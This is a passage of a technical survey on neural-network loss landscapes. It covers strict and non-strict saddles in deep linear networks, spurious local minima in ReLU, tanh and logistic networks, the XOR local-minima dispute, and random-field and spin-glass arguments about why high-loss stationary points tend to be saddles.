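W_1 = diag(2, 0), W_2 = diag(1, 0), W_3 = diag(1, 0).

The network computes diag(2, 0) and has loss 0.5. It uses the eigenvector with eigenvalue 4, so r = 1 and S = {1} is leading.

| Pivot | Inner block | Rank | Outer block | Rank |
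|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | Identity | 2 | W_1Σ_XY = diag(4, 0) | 1 |
| (3, 1) | W_2 = diag(1, 0) | 1 | Σ_XY = diag(2, 1) | 2 |
| (2, 1) | Identity | 2 | Σ_XYW_3 = diag(2, 0) | 1 |

Each pivot has a block of rank 1, so the point is tightened and the saddle is non-strict.

Replacing W_2 with the identity gives the saddle used as an example of Kawaguchi's Case I. The function and the loss stay the same, as do two rows of the table, but both blocks for the pivot (3, 1) now have rank 2. The point is therefore no longer tightened, and the saddle is strict. The pivot gives the indices of the matrices to change, W_3 and W_1. Putting a small ε in the lower-right corner of each lowers the loss by about ε². At the non-strict saddle, the same two changes leave the loss at exactly 0.5, because the zero in the lower-right corner of W_2 blocks the second signal.

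If W_1 is the only matrix of rank 2, for instance diag(2, 1), the pivot (3, 2) is not tightened. If W_3 is the only one, the pivot (2, 1) is not tightened. In this example, one matrix of rank 2 is enough to make the saddle strict, and the descent direction changes the other two matrices.

### Why the tightened saddle has no negative curvature

The sum of squares given earlier for the non-strict saddle shows that no direction there has negative curvature. The reason is that every possible gain comes with a larger cost. The only wrong entry of W is the lower-right one, and at second order only a joint change to W_3 and W_1 can affect it. If x is the lower-left entry of the change to W_3 and y the upper-right entry of the change to W_1, this lowers the loss by xy. But it also puts 2x and y in entries of W that should be 0, which costs

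½(4x² + y²),

or at least twice the possible gain.

The factor of two is the ratio of the entries of diag(2, 1), so the result depends on the network having used the larger one. Suppose instead that all three matrices are diag(0, 1). They all have rank 1, so the point is tightened, but S = {2} is not leading. The possible gain is now 2xy, with x the upper-right entry of the change to W_3 and y the lower-left entry of the change to W_1, and the cost is ½(x² + y²). With x = y = t, the loss is

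2 − t² + ½t⁴,

so the saddle is strict. This descent direction is Baldi and Hornik's tilt. It uses off-diagonal entries, and if all the matrices had to stay diagonal, the same point would be a non-strict saddle. Wendin and Altafini draw attention to this difference: an analysis limited to diagonal matrices can find non-strict saddles that are strict in the full weight space.

### The general proof

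Achour and colleagues reduce the general case to a similar calculation by changing coordinates in the hidden layers with invertible matrices, which preserves the ranks of the blocks and the type of saddle. In suitable coordinates, each matrix between the first and the last has the form

W_h = diag(I_r, Z_h),

where I_r is the identity matrix of size r. The part with I_r carries the r eigenvectors in use, and the leftover block Z_h is the rest of the layer. The first and last matrices have leftover blocks too:

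- W_1 has the r rows of U_SᵀR on top and Z_1 below.
- W_N has the r columns of U_S on the left and U_QZ_N on the right.

Here the columns of U_S are the eigenvectors in use and those of U_Q are the unused ones.

For a pivot (i, j), let

K_in = Z_{i−1}···Z_{j+1} and K_out = Z_{j−1}···Z_1Σ_XYU_QZ_N···Z_{i+1}.

The inner block has rank r + rank(K_in), and the outer block has rank r + rank(K_out), so the pivot is tightened exactly when K_in or K_out is zero.

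Now let the leftover blocks of W_i and W_j change by D_i and D_j. With the factor ½ in the loss, the error contributes

−tr(D_iK_inD_jK_out)

to the second-order change. This formula also explains the cycle, since moving the last factor of a product to the front does not change its trace.

If neither K_in nor K_out is zero, some choice of D_i and D_j makes the trace nonzero. The two changes may also raise the loss through their separate effects on the output. Achour and colleagues therefore choose changes that depend on a number β, for which the second-order change in the loss is

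aβ² + cβ,

with a ≥ 0 and c ≠ 0. For a small β of the opposite sign to c, this is negative, so the saddle is strict. The construction takes four cases, depending on whether the pivot includes the first layer, the last layer, both or neither.

If every pivot is tightened, all terms of the form tr(D_iK_inD_jK_out) vanish. The remaining terms come from changes that mix used and unused eigenvectors, like x and y in the example. When S is leading, the whole second-order change is a sum of squares, so it is never negative.

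Every stationary point has the block form, but not all weights of this form are stationary. Achour and colleagues show that such weights are stationary if r = r_max or at least two of the leftover blocks are zero. This gives an explicit formula for all the global minima, in which r = r_max, the eigenvectors are the leading ones, and the leftover blocks and coordinate changes can be chosen freely. Lejay, Lenotre and Toubra (2026), in *On the Loss Landscape of the Linear Neural Network*, describe a closed-form characterisation of all stationary weights as an open problem.

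The rank test also requires the loss to depend only on the end-to-end matrix. Chen and colleagues point out that the test no longer works when the loss includes weight decay, so they needed a different method to classify the stationary points in that case.

### The best predictor of each rank

Every non-strict saddle has a leading set S, so its end-to-end matrix minimises the squared error among all matrices of rank at most r. *Learning deep linear neural networks* had already proved this link between non-strict saddles and rank-constrained linear regression. Only a matrix of rank greater than r can have a lower error.

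The converse is false, because the two saddles that compute diag(2, 0) both solve the regression problem for rank 1, but only one of them is non-strict. Achour and colleagues prove that, for each rank from 0 to r_max − 1, every linear network with at least two hidden layers has both strict and non-strict saddles that compute the best predictor of that rank.

The function alone is not enough to distinguish the two. Lejay and colleagues relate the stationary points of the deep loss to those of the loss on matrices of a fixed rank, assuming only that the inputs have full rank. This describes which functions can occur at stationary points, but the curvature in weight space also depends on how the function is factored into the layers' weight matrices.

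Since r can take the values 0, 1, …, r_max − 1, the non-strict saddles share exactly r_max values of the loss. Without the factor ½, these are

tr Σ_YY − (λ_1 + … + λ_r).

For example, take the autoencoder with ten inputs and eigenvalues 10, 9, …, 1, and give it several hidden layers, the narrowest with three units. Its stationary points still belong to 176 classes according to the eigenvectors they use. Only three of these classes contain non-strict saddles:

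| Rank | Eigenvectors used | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 55 |
| 1 | 1 | 45 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 36 |

The saddle that uses eigenvectors 1, 2 and 4 has loss 29, just 1 more than the global minimum, but it is strict at any depth.

Achour and colleagues expect non-strict saddles to be much rarer than strict ones, because a non-strict saddle must be tightened, which imposes a rank condition on every pivot. They also expect the flat region around a non-strict saddle to be larger, which would make training more likely to slow down there. We therefore can't infer how often training slows down near non-strict saddles from their number alone.

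This matters for implicit regularisation, the tendency of training to favour simple solutions, here low-rank ones, even when the loss doesn't penalise complexity. In *Stability of Low-Rank Implicit Regularization in Perturbed Deep Matrix Factorization* (2026), for example, gradient descent plateaus near the best approximations of rank 1, 2 and 3. Achour and colleagues call this regularisation "light" near strict saddles and "strong" near non-strict ones, where they expect training to stay near the low-rank solution longer.

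### How the starting weights affect the kind of saddle

The weights of a linear network are balanced if W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} = W_jW_jᵀ for every pair of neighbouring layers. All the matrices then have the same rank. Repeated substitution also shows that the end-to-end matrix W satisfies WWᵀ = (W_NW_Nᵀ)^N, so W has that rank too. Every balanced stationary point is therefore tightened when the network has three or more matrices.

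Gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero, keeps the differences W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} − W_jW_jᵀ constant. In the two-weight network, this difference is a² − b², up to sign. Weights that start balanced therefore stay balanced, and if the flow then approaches a saddle with a leading set S, that saddle is non-strict. In the three-weight network, balanced weights all have the same absolute value, so the flow can approach the non-strict saddle at the origin but none of the strict saddles elsewhere on the axes.

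Wide networks with larger starting weights can behave differently. Simon Du and Wei Hu proved in 2019 that gradient descent reaches a global minimum with high probability if the hidden layers are wide enough and the weights start from Xavier initialisation, a standard random distribution. Achour and colleagues interpret part of that proof as showing that there are no non-strict saddles along the path, because A_1 = W_N···W_2 has full rank at every step. Since the hidden layers are at least as wide as the output, full rank in fact rules out every saddle, by the argument in Kawaguchi's Case I.

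A non-strict saddle can still attract almost no starting points. Achour, Hryniewicz and Westdickenberg (2025), in *Avoidance of non-strict saddle points by blow-up*, analysed the leading higher-order term of the loss and obtained a result that covers the origin of the three-weight network. Gradient flow converges to this origin from some points, such as a = b = c = −1, but these points have total volume zero. If their conjecture for more general saddles is true, the same holds for the all-zero point of every deep linear network with XYᵀ ≠ 0.

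### An experiment on escape times

Achour and colleagues also compared how long training stays near the two kinds of saddle. They used a linear network with ten inputs, four hidden layers of ten units each, and four outputs. For each run, they drew the inputs and targets of 100 training examples independently from Gaussian distributions.

Each run started near a saddle with r = 2 that used the two leading eigenvectors. They set the leftover blocks Z_2, Z_3 and Z_4 to the identity for a strict saddle and to zero for a non-strict one. Both saddles compute the same function, so they have the same loss. They then added random noise to each matrix, with a typical size of 10% of that matrix's norm, and trained the network with Adam, a gradient method that adapts the step size for each weight, using the default settings of the software library Keras.

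They defined the escape epoch as the first epoch (pass through the training examples) in which the loss fell below L − λ_3/2, where L is the loss at the saddle. This threshold is halfway between L and the loss at the stationary points that also use the third eigenvector.

Achour and colleagues ran Adam 10,000 times from near strict saddles and another 10,000 times from near non-strict ones, and plotted histograms of the epochs at which the runs escaped. Adam escaped the strict saddles quickly but usually took many more epochs to leave the non-strict ones, where the loss plateaued for a long time.

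They warn that someone could mistake such a plateau for a global minimum and stop training. The mistake would be particularly easy to make in this experiment because the loss at the saddle is typically no more than about 5% above the minimum. The gap is small because the targets are independent of the inputs, so even the best linear fit removes only about a tenth of their total squared size.

The two saddles being compared differ in more than strictness, however. With Z_2, Z_3 and Z_4 set to zero, all five leftover blocks vanish at the non-strict saddle, although three zero blocks would have been enough to make it non-strict. Raising the rank therefore requires a nonzero product of five small blocks, so the loss can fall below L only at fifth order. The middle matrices also have norm √10 at the strict saddle and √2 at the non-strict one, so noise proportional to the norm is more than twice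 as large in those layers at the strict saddle.

The experiment therefore shows a clear difference between a strict saddle and a very flat non-strict one, but it does not measure how escape time grows with the order at which the loss first falls. In a 2025 presentation of the work, Achour and colleagues listed among the open questions how long it takes to escape non-strict saddles and how to classify saddles by higher-order terms.

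## Do the results hold for nonlinear networks?

A corollary in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* applies Kawaguchi's theorem to networks that use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the activation function max(0, u), but only after averaging has removed the nonlinearity from the loss. The actual losses of networks with ReLU, logistic or tanh units can have spurious local minima, even when the networks have more hidden units than training examples.

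### Kawaguchi's corollary for ReLU networks

A ReLU passes on a positive input unchanged and otherwise outputs zero. We can therefore write the output of a ReLU network as a sum over paths, where each path runs from one input coordinate through one unit per layer to the output:

ŷ = q Σ_p Z_p x_p w_p⁽¹⁾w_p⁽²⁾···w_p⁽ᴺ⁾.

Here x_p is the input coordinate where path p starts, w_p⁽ᵏ⁾ is its weight in layer k, and q is a fixed scaling factor. Z_p is 1 if every unit on the path has a positive input, and 0 otherwise. Without q and Z_p, the sum is the matrix product W_N···W_1x written out in full.

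Corollary 3.2 makes two assumptions about the Z_p:

- Each Z_p is random and equals 1 with the same probability ρ.
- The Z_p are independent of the inputs and the weights.

Both come from earlier work by Anna Choromanska and colleagues, who used seven assumptions to relate the loss to a spin-glass model from physics. Kawaguchi claimed to have partly solved the open problem of discarding those assumptions.

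Under the two assumptions, the average of Z_p is ρ for every path, so with q = 1/ρ the average output equals that of a linear network. Kawaguchi defines the loss as ½ Σ_i ‖E[ŷ_i] − y_i‖², where E is the average over the Z_p. This is the loss of a linear network, so all four parts of the theorem apply to it.

The order of the two operations matters. Suppose the network has one hidden unit with weights a and b, and one training example with input and target 1. The random output is ab/ρ with probability ρ and 0 otherwise. Averaging the output before taking the loss gives ½(ab − 1)², but averaging the loss itself gives

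½(ab − 1)² + ½((1 − ρ)/ρ)(ab)².

The extra term is half the variance of the output. If ρ = ½, the term moves the minimum from ab = 1 to ab = ½.

A real ReLU isn't random at all. In this network the path is active exactly when a is positive, so the loss is

½(b·max(0, a) − 1)².

When a is negative, the output is zero for all nearby weights, so the loss stays at ½. Every such point is a spurious local minimum, although the averaged loss ½(ab − 1)² has none.

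The independence assumption fails in larger networks for the same reason. A unit is active when a weighted sum of its inputs is positive, which depends on both the weights and the data. Kawaguchi acknowledged that the assumption is unrealistic. The assumption also removes the reason for using ReLUs, because the averaged network can compute only linear functions. On exclusive-or, the best linear function with a constant term outputs 0.5 for all four patterns, whereas two ReLUs solve the task exactly with max(0, x_1 + x_2) − 2max(0, x_1 + x_2 − 1). The corollary therefore restates the linear theorem and provides no evidence about the loss people minimise when they train a ReLU network.

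### One unit with conflicting examples

Sontag and Sussmann's single tanh unit has a spurious local minimum because its 125 training examples set up a conflict. Since tanh(−u) = −tanh(u), reversing the signs of both an input vector and its target doesn't change the error. We can therefore describe the examples as targets of 1 or −1 on six input vectors.

For each of five linearly independent input vectors, 15 examples have the target 1 and one has the target −1. The best single output for these 16 examples is 7/8, and the unit gives this output on all five vectors when its five weights, one of which acts as the threshold, all equal ½ ln 15, or about 1.35. The other 45 examples have the input (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and the target −1. Their weighted sum is about 6.8, so the unit outputs almost exactly 1.

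These 45 examples have nearly the largest possible error, but tanh is so flat at 6.8 that they contribute almost nothing to the gradient. With a linear unit, their contribution would grow with the error. The other 80 examples keep the weights from moving far, and a local minimum very close by has a loss of about 199, while setting all the weights to zero gives a loss of only 125.

Sontag and Sussmann also reported that, for a single unit, every local minimum is global if some choice of weights classifies every example correctly and the loss does not penalise outputs that go beyond their targets.

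### Local minima that copy the best linear fit

A network with a piecewise linear activation function can behave like a linear network near some weight settings. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018) used this in *Small Nonlinearities in Activation Functions Create Bad Local Minima in Neural Networks* to construct spurious local minima for almost any realistic data set.

For example, take the inputs 0, 1 and 2 with targets 0, 0 and 1. The least-squares line is x/2 − 1/6, with loss 1/12. A network can reproduce this line with a hidden unit that computes max(0, x/2 + 5/6) and an output unit that subtracts 1. The hidden unit's input is positive for all three examples and stays so after any small change to the weights. Nearby networks therefore also compute straight lines on these examples, and no straight line has a lower loss. But the network could fit all three targets exactly with max(0, x − 1),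 so the point is a spurious local minimum.

Theorem 1 of Yun and colleagues covers networks with one hidden layer of at least two units, one output, and an activation function with slope s_+ > 0 for positive inputs and a different slope s_− ≥ 0 for negative ones. If the training inputs are distinct and no linear function with a constant term fits the data exactly, the squared loss has infinitely many spurious local minima, all with the same loss as the least-squares linear fit.

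To prove that these minima are spurious, Yun and colleagues sort the examples by their least-squares predictions and divide them into a lower and an upper group. Two hidden units, one increasing and one decreasing, can then shift the predictions of the two groups by equal amounts in opposite directions. If r is the sum of the errors ȳ_i − y_i in the lower group, where ȳ_i is the least-squares prediction, the loss changes by

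−2r((s_+ − s_−)/(s_+ + s_−))γ

plus terms in γ², where γ controls the size and direction of the shift. If r is not zero, a small γ of the right sign lowers the loss. A separate argument covers data for which r is zero at every possible division.

The two slopes can be 1 and 1 + ε, so an arbitrarily small change to the activation function is enough to make the linear theorem fail. The first-order gain from this construction is proportional to the difference in slopes, so it is small when ε is small.

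### Three examples and two hidden units

The previous construction relies on straight pieces, which the logistic function does not have. For smooth activation functions, Yun and colleagues give an example with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

| Input | Target |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 |
| (½, ½) | 1 |

The third input is halfway between the other two, so a linear function with a constant term has to give it the average of their outputs. The best such function outputs 1/3 everywhere and has loss 1/3. Yun and colleagues prove that the network has a local minimum with this loss, although its global minimum is zero. Their proof covers the logistic function, tanh and several other common activation functions, including ReLU.

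With the logistic function, we can write down such a minimum and check it without the Hessian. If all four input weights are −ln 2, both output weights are ½, and the constant terms are zero, each hidden unit has input −ln 2 and output 1/3 on every example, so the network also outputs 1/3.

The logistic function is convex for negative inputs. As long as the inputs to the hidden units stay negative and the output weights stay positive, the third output is therefore at most s, the average of the first two. For s below 1, the loss is then at least

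½[2s² + (1 − s)²],

which is never less than 1/3. Small changes to the weights cannot break these conditions, so the point is a local minimum.

An exact fit requires one hidden unit to have a negative output weight. Input weights of (−ln 2, ln 2) for the first unit and (−ln 3, 0) for the second, with output weights of about 84 and −111, give the outputs 0, 0 and 1. The global minimum is therefore far from the local one in weight space.

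### How often training reaches a spurious minimum

These constructions prove that spurious local minima exist, but training might rarely reach them. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, studied a case where training often reaches them. A fixed target network adds the outputs of k ReLUs, whose weight vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. A second network with n ReLUs is trained to match it. The loss is half the squared error averaged over the whole distribution of standard Gaussian inputs, so its minima cannot result from an unlucky finite training set. If n is at least k, the global minimum is zero.

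Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent 1,000 times for each pair of sizes up to 20, from random starting weights. The table gives the share of runs that ended close to a verified spurious minimum:

| Target units k | n = k | n = k + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | None found |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |
| 20 | 94% | Not tested |

With two or more extra units, the experiments found no spurious minima at any size tested. One extra unit helped much less in the larger networks, so two may not be enough at sizes above 20.

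A run of gradient descent only approaches a stationary point, so Safran and Shamir used a computer-assisted proof to show that a true local minimum lay nearby. Suppose that at the final weights the gradient has length at most ε, the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian is λ > 0, and B bounds the third derivatives. Moving a distance t in any direction then changes the loss by at least

−εt + ½λt² − Bt³/6.

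If ε is small enough, this is positive at some distance r. The loss is then higher everywhere on the sphere of radius r than at its centre, so there must be a local minimum inside. They computed the bounds with guaranteed precision to exclude rounding errors. They also bounded how fast the loss can change, which showed that the minimum was not global.

In the six-unit network, the three runs that failed all reached the same minimum, apart from the order of the units. Five units had each nearly learned a different target vector, with a component of 0.99 along it, but also had a component of 0.31 along the sixth target. The last unit pointed away from that target, with a component of −0.60. The loss was about 0.025. The smallest Hessian eigenvalue was about 0.005, so this minimum has no flat directions, unlike the minima that copy a linear fit.

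### The dispute over exclusive-or

The exclusive-or (XOR) task shows how hard it is to identify a local minimum from numerical results alone. In 1991, Paulo Lisboa and Stavros Perantonis described all the stationary points of a network for this task and, with the help of simulations, concluded that some were local minima. *XOR has no local minima* (Hamey, 1998) proved that there were none by finding routes along which training could escape from each supposed minimum.

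Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers, in *The local minima of the error surface of the 2-2-1 XOR network* (1999), explained the disagreement for a network with two hidden units. They found regions of local minima only where one or both hidden units are saturated on at least two of the four patterns. A saturated unit's output is at a limit of the activation function, which a logistic unit reaches only with infinite weights. From every finite weight setting, there is a path to zero error along which the error strictly decreases.

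The function ½ + e^(−w) behaves similarly as w grows. It falls towards ½ without reaching a minimum, but its slope soon becomes too small to notice. On a computer, rounding can make the slope exactly zero. The derivative of the logistic function is h(1 − h), where h is its output, so it becomes zero when h rounds to 1. This happens when the input exceeds about 17 in single precision or 37 in double precision. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers gave this as the reason experiments with higher precision find fewer "local minima". It also fits the two failed runs of Rumelhart and colleagues, in which the weights kept growing.

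The result depends on the architecture. *The Error Surface of the Simplest XOR Network Has Only Global Minima* (1996) reports that a still smaller network, with one hidden unit and direct connections from the inputs to the output, has only saddles apart from its global minima. But in *A local minimum for the 2-3-1 XOR network*, Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers (1999) found a region of local minima with nonzero error in a network with three hidden units. Adding a hidden unit can thus create spurious minima for the same task.

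Numerical searches have also found many stationary points in such networks. Coetzee and Stonick (1996), in *488 Solutions to the XOR Problem*, found far more saddles than local minima in two small test problems. Mehta, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks*, found that the number of minima and the number of saddles with one descending direction both grew rapidly, as did the ratio of these saddles to minima.

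### What a very wide layer guarantees

If a network has at least as many hidden units as training examples, it can usually fit any targets. Let F be the matrix of hidden-unit outputs, with one row for each of the m training examples and one column for each hidden unit. In a network with one hidden layer and a linear output, the gradient for the output weights is Fᵀe, where e is the vector of training errors. If F has rank m, Fᵀe is zero only if e is zero, so any stationary point where F has rank m is a global minimum.

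If the first layer has at least m logistic units and the inputs are distinct, almost every choice of first-layer weights gives F rank m. In 1995, Xiao-Hu Yu and Guo-An Chen published a stronger claim, which Ding, Li and Sun (2019) proved false in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations*. Yu and Chen had claimed that every local minimum is global if a network has one logistic hidden layer with at least m units and some input coordinate takes a different value on every example.

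The three-example data set above provides a counterexample. If the network has three or more hidden units, all with input weights of −ln 2, and its output weights are positive and add up to 1, the output is again 1/3. The convexity argument does not depend on the number of units, so this is a local minimum with loss 1/3. The network satisfies all of Yu and Chen's conditions.

At this minimum, the hidden units all give the same output on every example, so F has rank 1. A tiny change to the first-layer weights can raise its rank to 3, and some choice of output weights then fits the data exactly. But the columns of F are still nearly identical, so an exact fit needs huge output weights of both signs to magnify their small differences. These weights grow as the change shrinks, so the exact fits stay far from the local minimum.

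Nguyen and Hein (2017), in *The loss surface of deep and wide neural networks*, proved a more careful result for networks of any depth. The training inputs must be distinct, and the activation function must be smooth and strictly increasing, like the logistic function, tanh or softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. The squared loss is one of many losses that the theorem allows. A stationary point is then a global minimum if three conditions hold:

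- Some hidden layer, layer k, has at least m − 1 units.
- Each weight matrix above layer k + 1 has rank equal to the number of units it feeds into.
- The stationary point is non-degenerate: the Hessian for the weights of some set of layers above layer k, including layer k + 1, has no zero eigenvalue.

The width is m − 1 rather than m because each unit in the next layer also has a constant term, which adds a column of ones to F. The second condition means the layers cannot get wider after layer k + 1.

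When F with this extra column has rank m, changing the inputs to layer k + 1 at a stationary point has no first-order effect on the loss for any example. The activation function has a positive slope and the upper matrices have full rank, so the same is true of every later layer. At the output, the error on every example is therefore as small as possible.

The third condition, non-degeneracy, can hold only when layer k has exactly m − 1 units. A unit in layer k + 1 has one weight for each unit in layer k, plus a constant term. If layer k has m or more units, these parameters outnumber the examples, so some change to them leaves the unit's input the same on all m examples. The loss is flat in that direction, so the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue. In wider layers, we can still use the rank of F to identify global minima, but this does not rule out spurious local minima where the rank is too low.

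### Bad minima at any width and depth

Ding and colleagues first conjectured that sufficiently wide networks with one hidden layer have no spurious local minima. They proved this for one or two training examples and a large class of activation functions, including the logistic function. When their proof failed for three examples, they looked for a counterexample and found a construction that produces spurious local minima for three or more examples.

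Their Theorem 1 shows that for almost any set of inputs, there are targets that give the squared loss a spurious local minimum. It holds for any depth and any widths, as long as the last hidden layer has at least two units. The activation function σ only has to be smooth near some point where σ, σ′ and σ″ are all nonzero. For d-dimensional inputs, the number of examples m must exceed d²/2 + 3d/2, so a network with ten-dimensional inputs needs at least 66 examples.

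Ding and colleagues set all first-layer weights to zero, make the remaining weights positive, and choose the biases so that every hidden unit in every layer receives the input a. The network then gives the same output for all examples. A small change to the weights can add to this output a constant, terms proportional to the input coordinates and to their products and squares, and much smaller terms. They choose the targets so that the errors are uncorrelated with the constant, the coordinates and their products, but not with the squares. Because of the sign of σ″, the squared terms can move the output in only one direction, and with these targets, moving it that way raises the loss.

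In the simple case of the three-example network, the inputs lie on a line, where we can give them the positions −1, 1 and 0. The errors, output minus target, are 1/3, 1/3 and −2/3. They add up to zero, and so do their products with the positions, but their products with the squared positions add up to 2/3. Since the logistic function is convex at −ln 2, small changes can only add a positive multiple of the squared positions, which raises the loss.

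For a given set of inputs, the targets in Theorem 1 form a set of zero volume, so randomly chosen targets would almost never satisfy it. Two further theorems address this limitation:

- For activation functions with a straight segment, such as ReLU, almost all targets give a local minimum with nonzero loss if every hidden layer is wider than the input and m > d + 1. The minimum is spurious whenever the network can fit the data exactly.
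- For one hidden layer of at least m logistic units, with one input, one output and more than five examples, the suitable targets have positive volume. The proof starts from a minimum of a one-unit network and splits that unit into many.

Nguyen and Hein's theorem is compatible with these results because the minima in Theorem 1 are degenerate. At these minima, all the hidden units in a layer give the same output on every example, so F has rank 1 and shifting output weight from one unit to another leaves the loss unchanged. Yu and Chen's theorem fails because it does not exclude such points.

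Moving along the flat directions can also lead to a point where the loss can decrease. In the three-example network, moving output weight from one hidden unit to another leaves the loss at 1/3. Once one of the output weights becomes slightly negative, the convexity argument no longer applies and the point is a strict saddle. Petzka and Sminchisescu (2018), in *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks*, proved that spurious local minima can also be escaped in extremely wide logistic networks whose layers get narrower after the wide one. Every spurious local minimum in these networks belongs to a connected set of local minima from which a path leads to lower loss without the loss ever increasing. Gradient descent may still stop in such a set because the gradient is zero throughout it.

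## Why might most high-loss stationary points of large networks be saddles?

Constructed examples prove that nonlinear networks can have spurious local minima, but they don't prove that such minima are common. Other researchers treat the loss of a large network as a random function of very many variables and calculate what its typical stationary points look like. In the random functions that physicists have studied, nearly all stationary points with high values are saddles. The evidence that this also holds for real networks is weaker than it first appeared.

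### Counting signs

At a local minimum, none of the Hessian's eigenvalues can be negative, and there is one eigenvalue for every weight. *Optimization in Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides from SLDS LMU, compares their signs to coin tosses. If each eigenvalue were positive or negative with equal probability, independently of the others, then 100 eigenvalues would all be positive with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Low-dimensional pictures are a poor guide here because, as Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) pointed out in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, a random function of one variable has many minima and maxima but almost never a saddle.

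The eigenvalues of a random matrix are not independent, however. Take a symmetric 2 × 2 matrix with diagonal entries a and c and off-diagonal entry b, all Gaussian with mean zero. Let a and c have variance 1 and b variance ½, the standard choice. The eigenvalues are m ± r, where

m = (a + c)/2 and r² = ((a − c)/2)² + b².

Both eigenvalues are positive only if m > r. Since m, (a − c)/2 and b are independent with equal variances, this condition describes a cone around the m-axis with a half-angle of 45 degrees. Its probability is (1 − cos 45°)/2, or about 0.146, compared with 0.25 if the eigenvalues' signs were independent coin tosses. The eigenvalues tend to lie apart, which makes them less likely to both be positive.

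In a larger matrix, every pair of eigenvalues repels in this way. Dean and Majumdar, in *Large Deviations of Extreme Eigenvalues of Random Matrices*, treat the eigenvalues as electric charges on a line, which repel one another while a spring-like force pulls them towards zero. Normally half of them lie on each side. Forcing all D charges onto the positive side costs an energy proportional to D², because the number of pairs grows as D². The probability that every eigenvalue is positive therefore falls roughly as

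exp(−(ln 3/4) D²) ≈ exp(−0.275 D²).

For D = 100, this leading term is about 10⁻¹¹⁹³.

Even if spurious local minima are rare, gradient descent may still end at one, because it almost never converges to a strict saddle. In Safran and Shamir's largest networks, nearly all runs ended at a spurious minimum. The argument therefore also requires showing that these minima have low loss. This was the case in Safran and Shamir's six-unit network, where the loss at the spurious minimum was less than 1% of the loss of a network that always outputs zero.

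### Stationary points of a random landscape

A Gaussian random field assigns a random value to every point in space, with similar values at nearby points. In *The statistics of critical points of Gaussian fields on large-dimensional spaces*, Bray and Dean (2006) studied a field with mean zero and the same statistics everywhere and in every direction. To find how curvature varies with the field's value, they computed the average number of stationary points for each value and each share of negative eigenvalues.

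The result depends on a correlation between height and curvature. Where the field is far below its mean, it tends to curve upwards in every direction, back towards the mean. At a typical stationary point, the histogram of Hessian eigenvalues is a semicircle, and the centre of the semicircle moves to the right as the value of the field falls. At a threshold ε_c, which is negative, the whole semicircle lies to the right of zero. Bray and Dean's formulas then give these typical shares in high dimensions:

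| Value of the field | Share of negative eigenvalues |
|---|---|
| ε_c | 0% |
| 0.9 ε_c | 2% |
| 0.5 ε_c | 20% |
| 0 (the mean) | 50% |
| −0.5 ε_c | 80% |
| −ε_c | 100% |

Below ε_c almost all stationary points are minima, and above −ε_c almost all are maxima. Between these values most are saddles, and saddles at higher ε have more directions of descent.

This calculation also shows that the exp(−0.275 D²) estimate does not apply to the field's minima. In Dean and Majumdar's matrices, the spring-like force holds the centre of the charges near zero. At a stationary point of a Gaussian field, this force barely resists a common shift, so all the charges can move to the right together without getting closer to one another. The probability of such a shift falls exponentially in D rather than D². Minima make up roughly e⁻ᴰ of the stationary points, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ for D = 100. They are still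 extremely rare, but far more common than the random-matrix estimate suggests.

Dauphin and colleagues concluded from this work that most local minima are probably almost as good as the global one. Bray and Dean's formulas support the weaker claim that most minima have nearly the same value. A larger region contains more minima, and the lowest of them is deeper, but the value of a typical minimum does not change, so the gap between the lowest and the typical minimum grows with the region. Azaïs and Delmas (2025), in *Landscape k-complexity of isotropic centered Gaussian fields*, found three regimes, depending on how fast the volume grows with the dimension. Only one of them has layers in which the number of negative eigenvalues determines how low a stationary point can be.

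### Searching for stationary points in small networks

Dauphin and colleagues tested whether neural networks show the same relation between height and curvature. They used small networks and two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of objects and animals). They shrank the images to 10 × 10 pixels so that they could compute the Hessian exactly.

They looked for stationary points with Newton's method. At each step, it approximates the loss by a quadratic function and moves to the stationary point of that function. If g is the gradient and H the Hessian, the step p solves

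Hp = −g.

Near a strict saddle, gradient descent moves away along directions of negative curvature, but Newton's method moves towards the saddle in every direction. Newton's method can therefore find saddles as well as minima.

For MNIST, Dauphin and colleagues ran 200 searches on a network with one hidden layer. Half started from weights reached in the first 20 epochs of training, plus a little random noise, and half from random weights. For CIFAR-10, they trained 100 tanh networks for 10 to 300 epochs and started searches from weights saved along the way.

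In both cases, the points they found lay close to a curve on which the share of negative eigenvalues rose with the error. The distribution of eigenvalues also moved to the left as the error increased, as in a Gaussian field. But it was not a semicircle, and it had a large peak at zero.

The choice of starting points may have influenced the curve. Bray and Dean had raised this concern about similar searches in models of glass. Those searches start from states the system tends to occupy, whereas Bray and Dean's formula counts all stationary points equally. Searches that start along a training path likewise sample the stationary points near that path.

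### A spin-glass model of the loss

Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, tried to explain why networks should resemble random functions at all. They started from the output of a ReLU network written as a sum over paths, and simplified it until the loss matched the energy of a spin glass, a magnet whose atoms interact with random strengths. Apart from constants, the result is

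L(w) = Λ^(−(N−1)/2) Σ X_{i_1…i_N} w_{i_1}···w_{i_N}, with Σ w_i² = Λ.

Here N is the number of weight matrices, Λ is the number of distinct weights in the simplified network, and the coefficients X are independent Gaussian numbers. Antonio Auffinger, Gérard Ben Arous and Jiří Černý had already worked out where the stationary points of this function lie.

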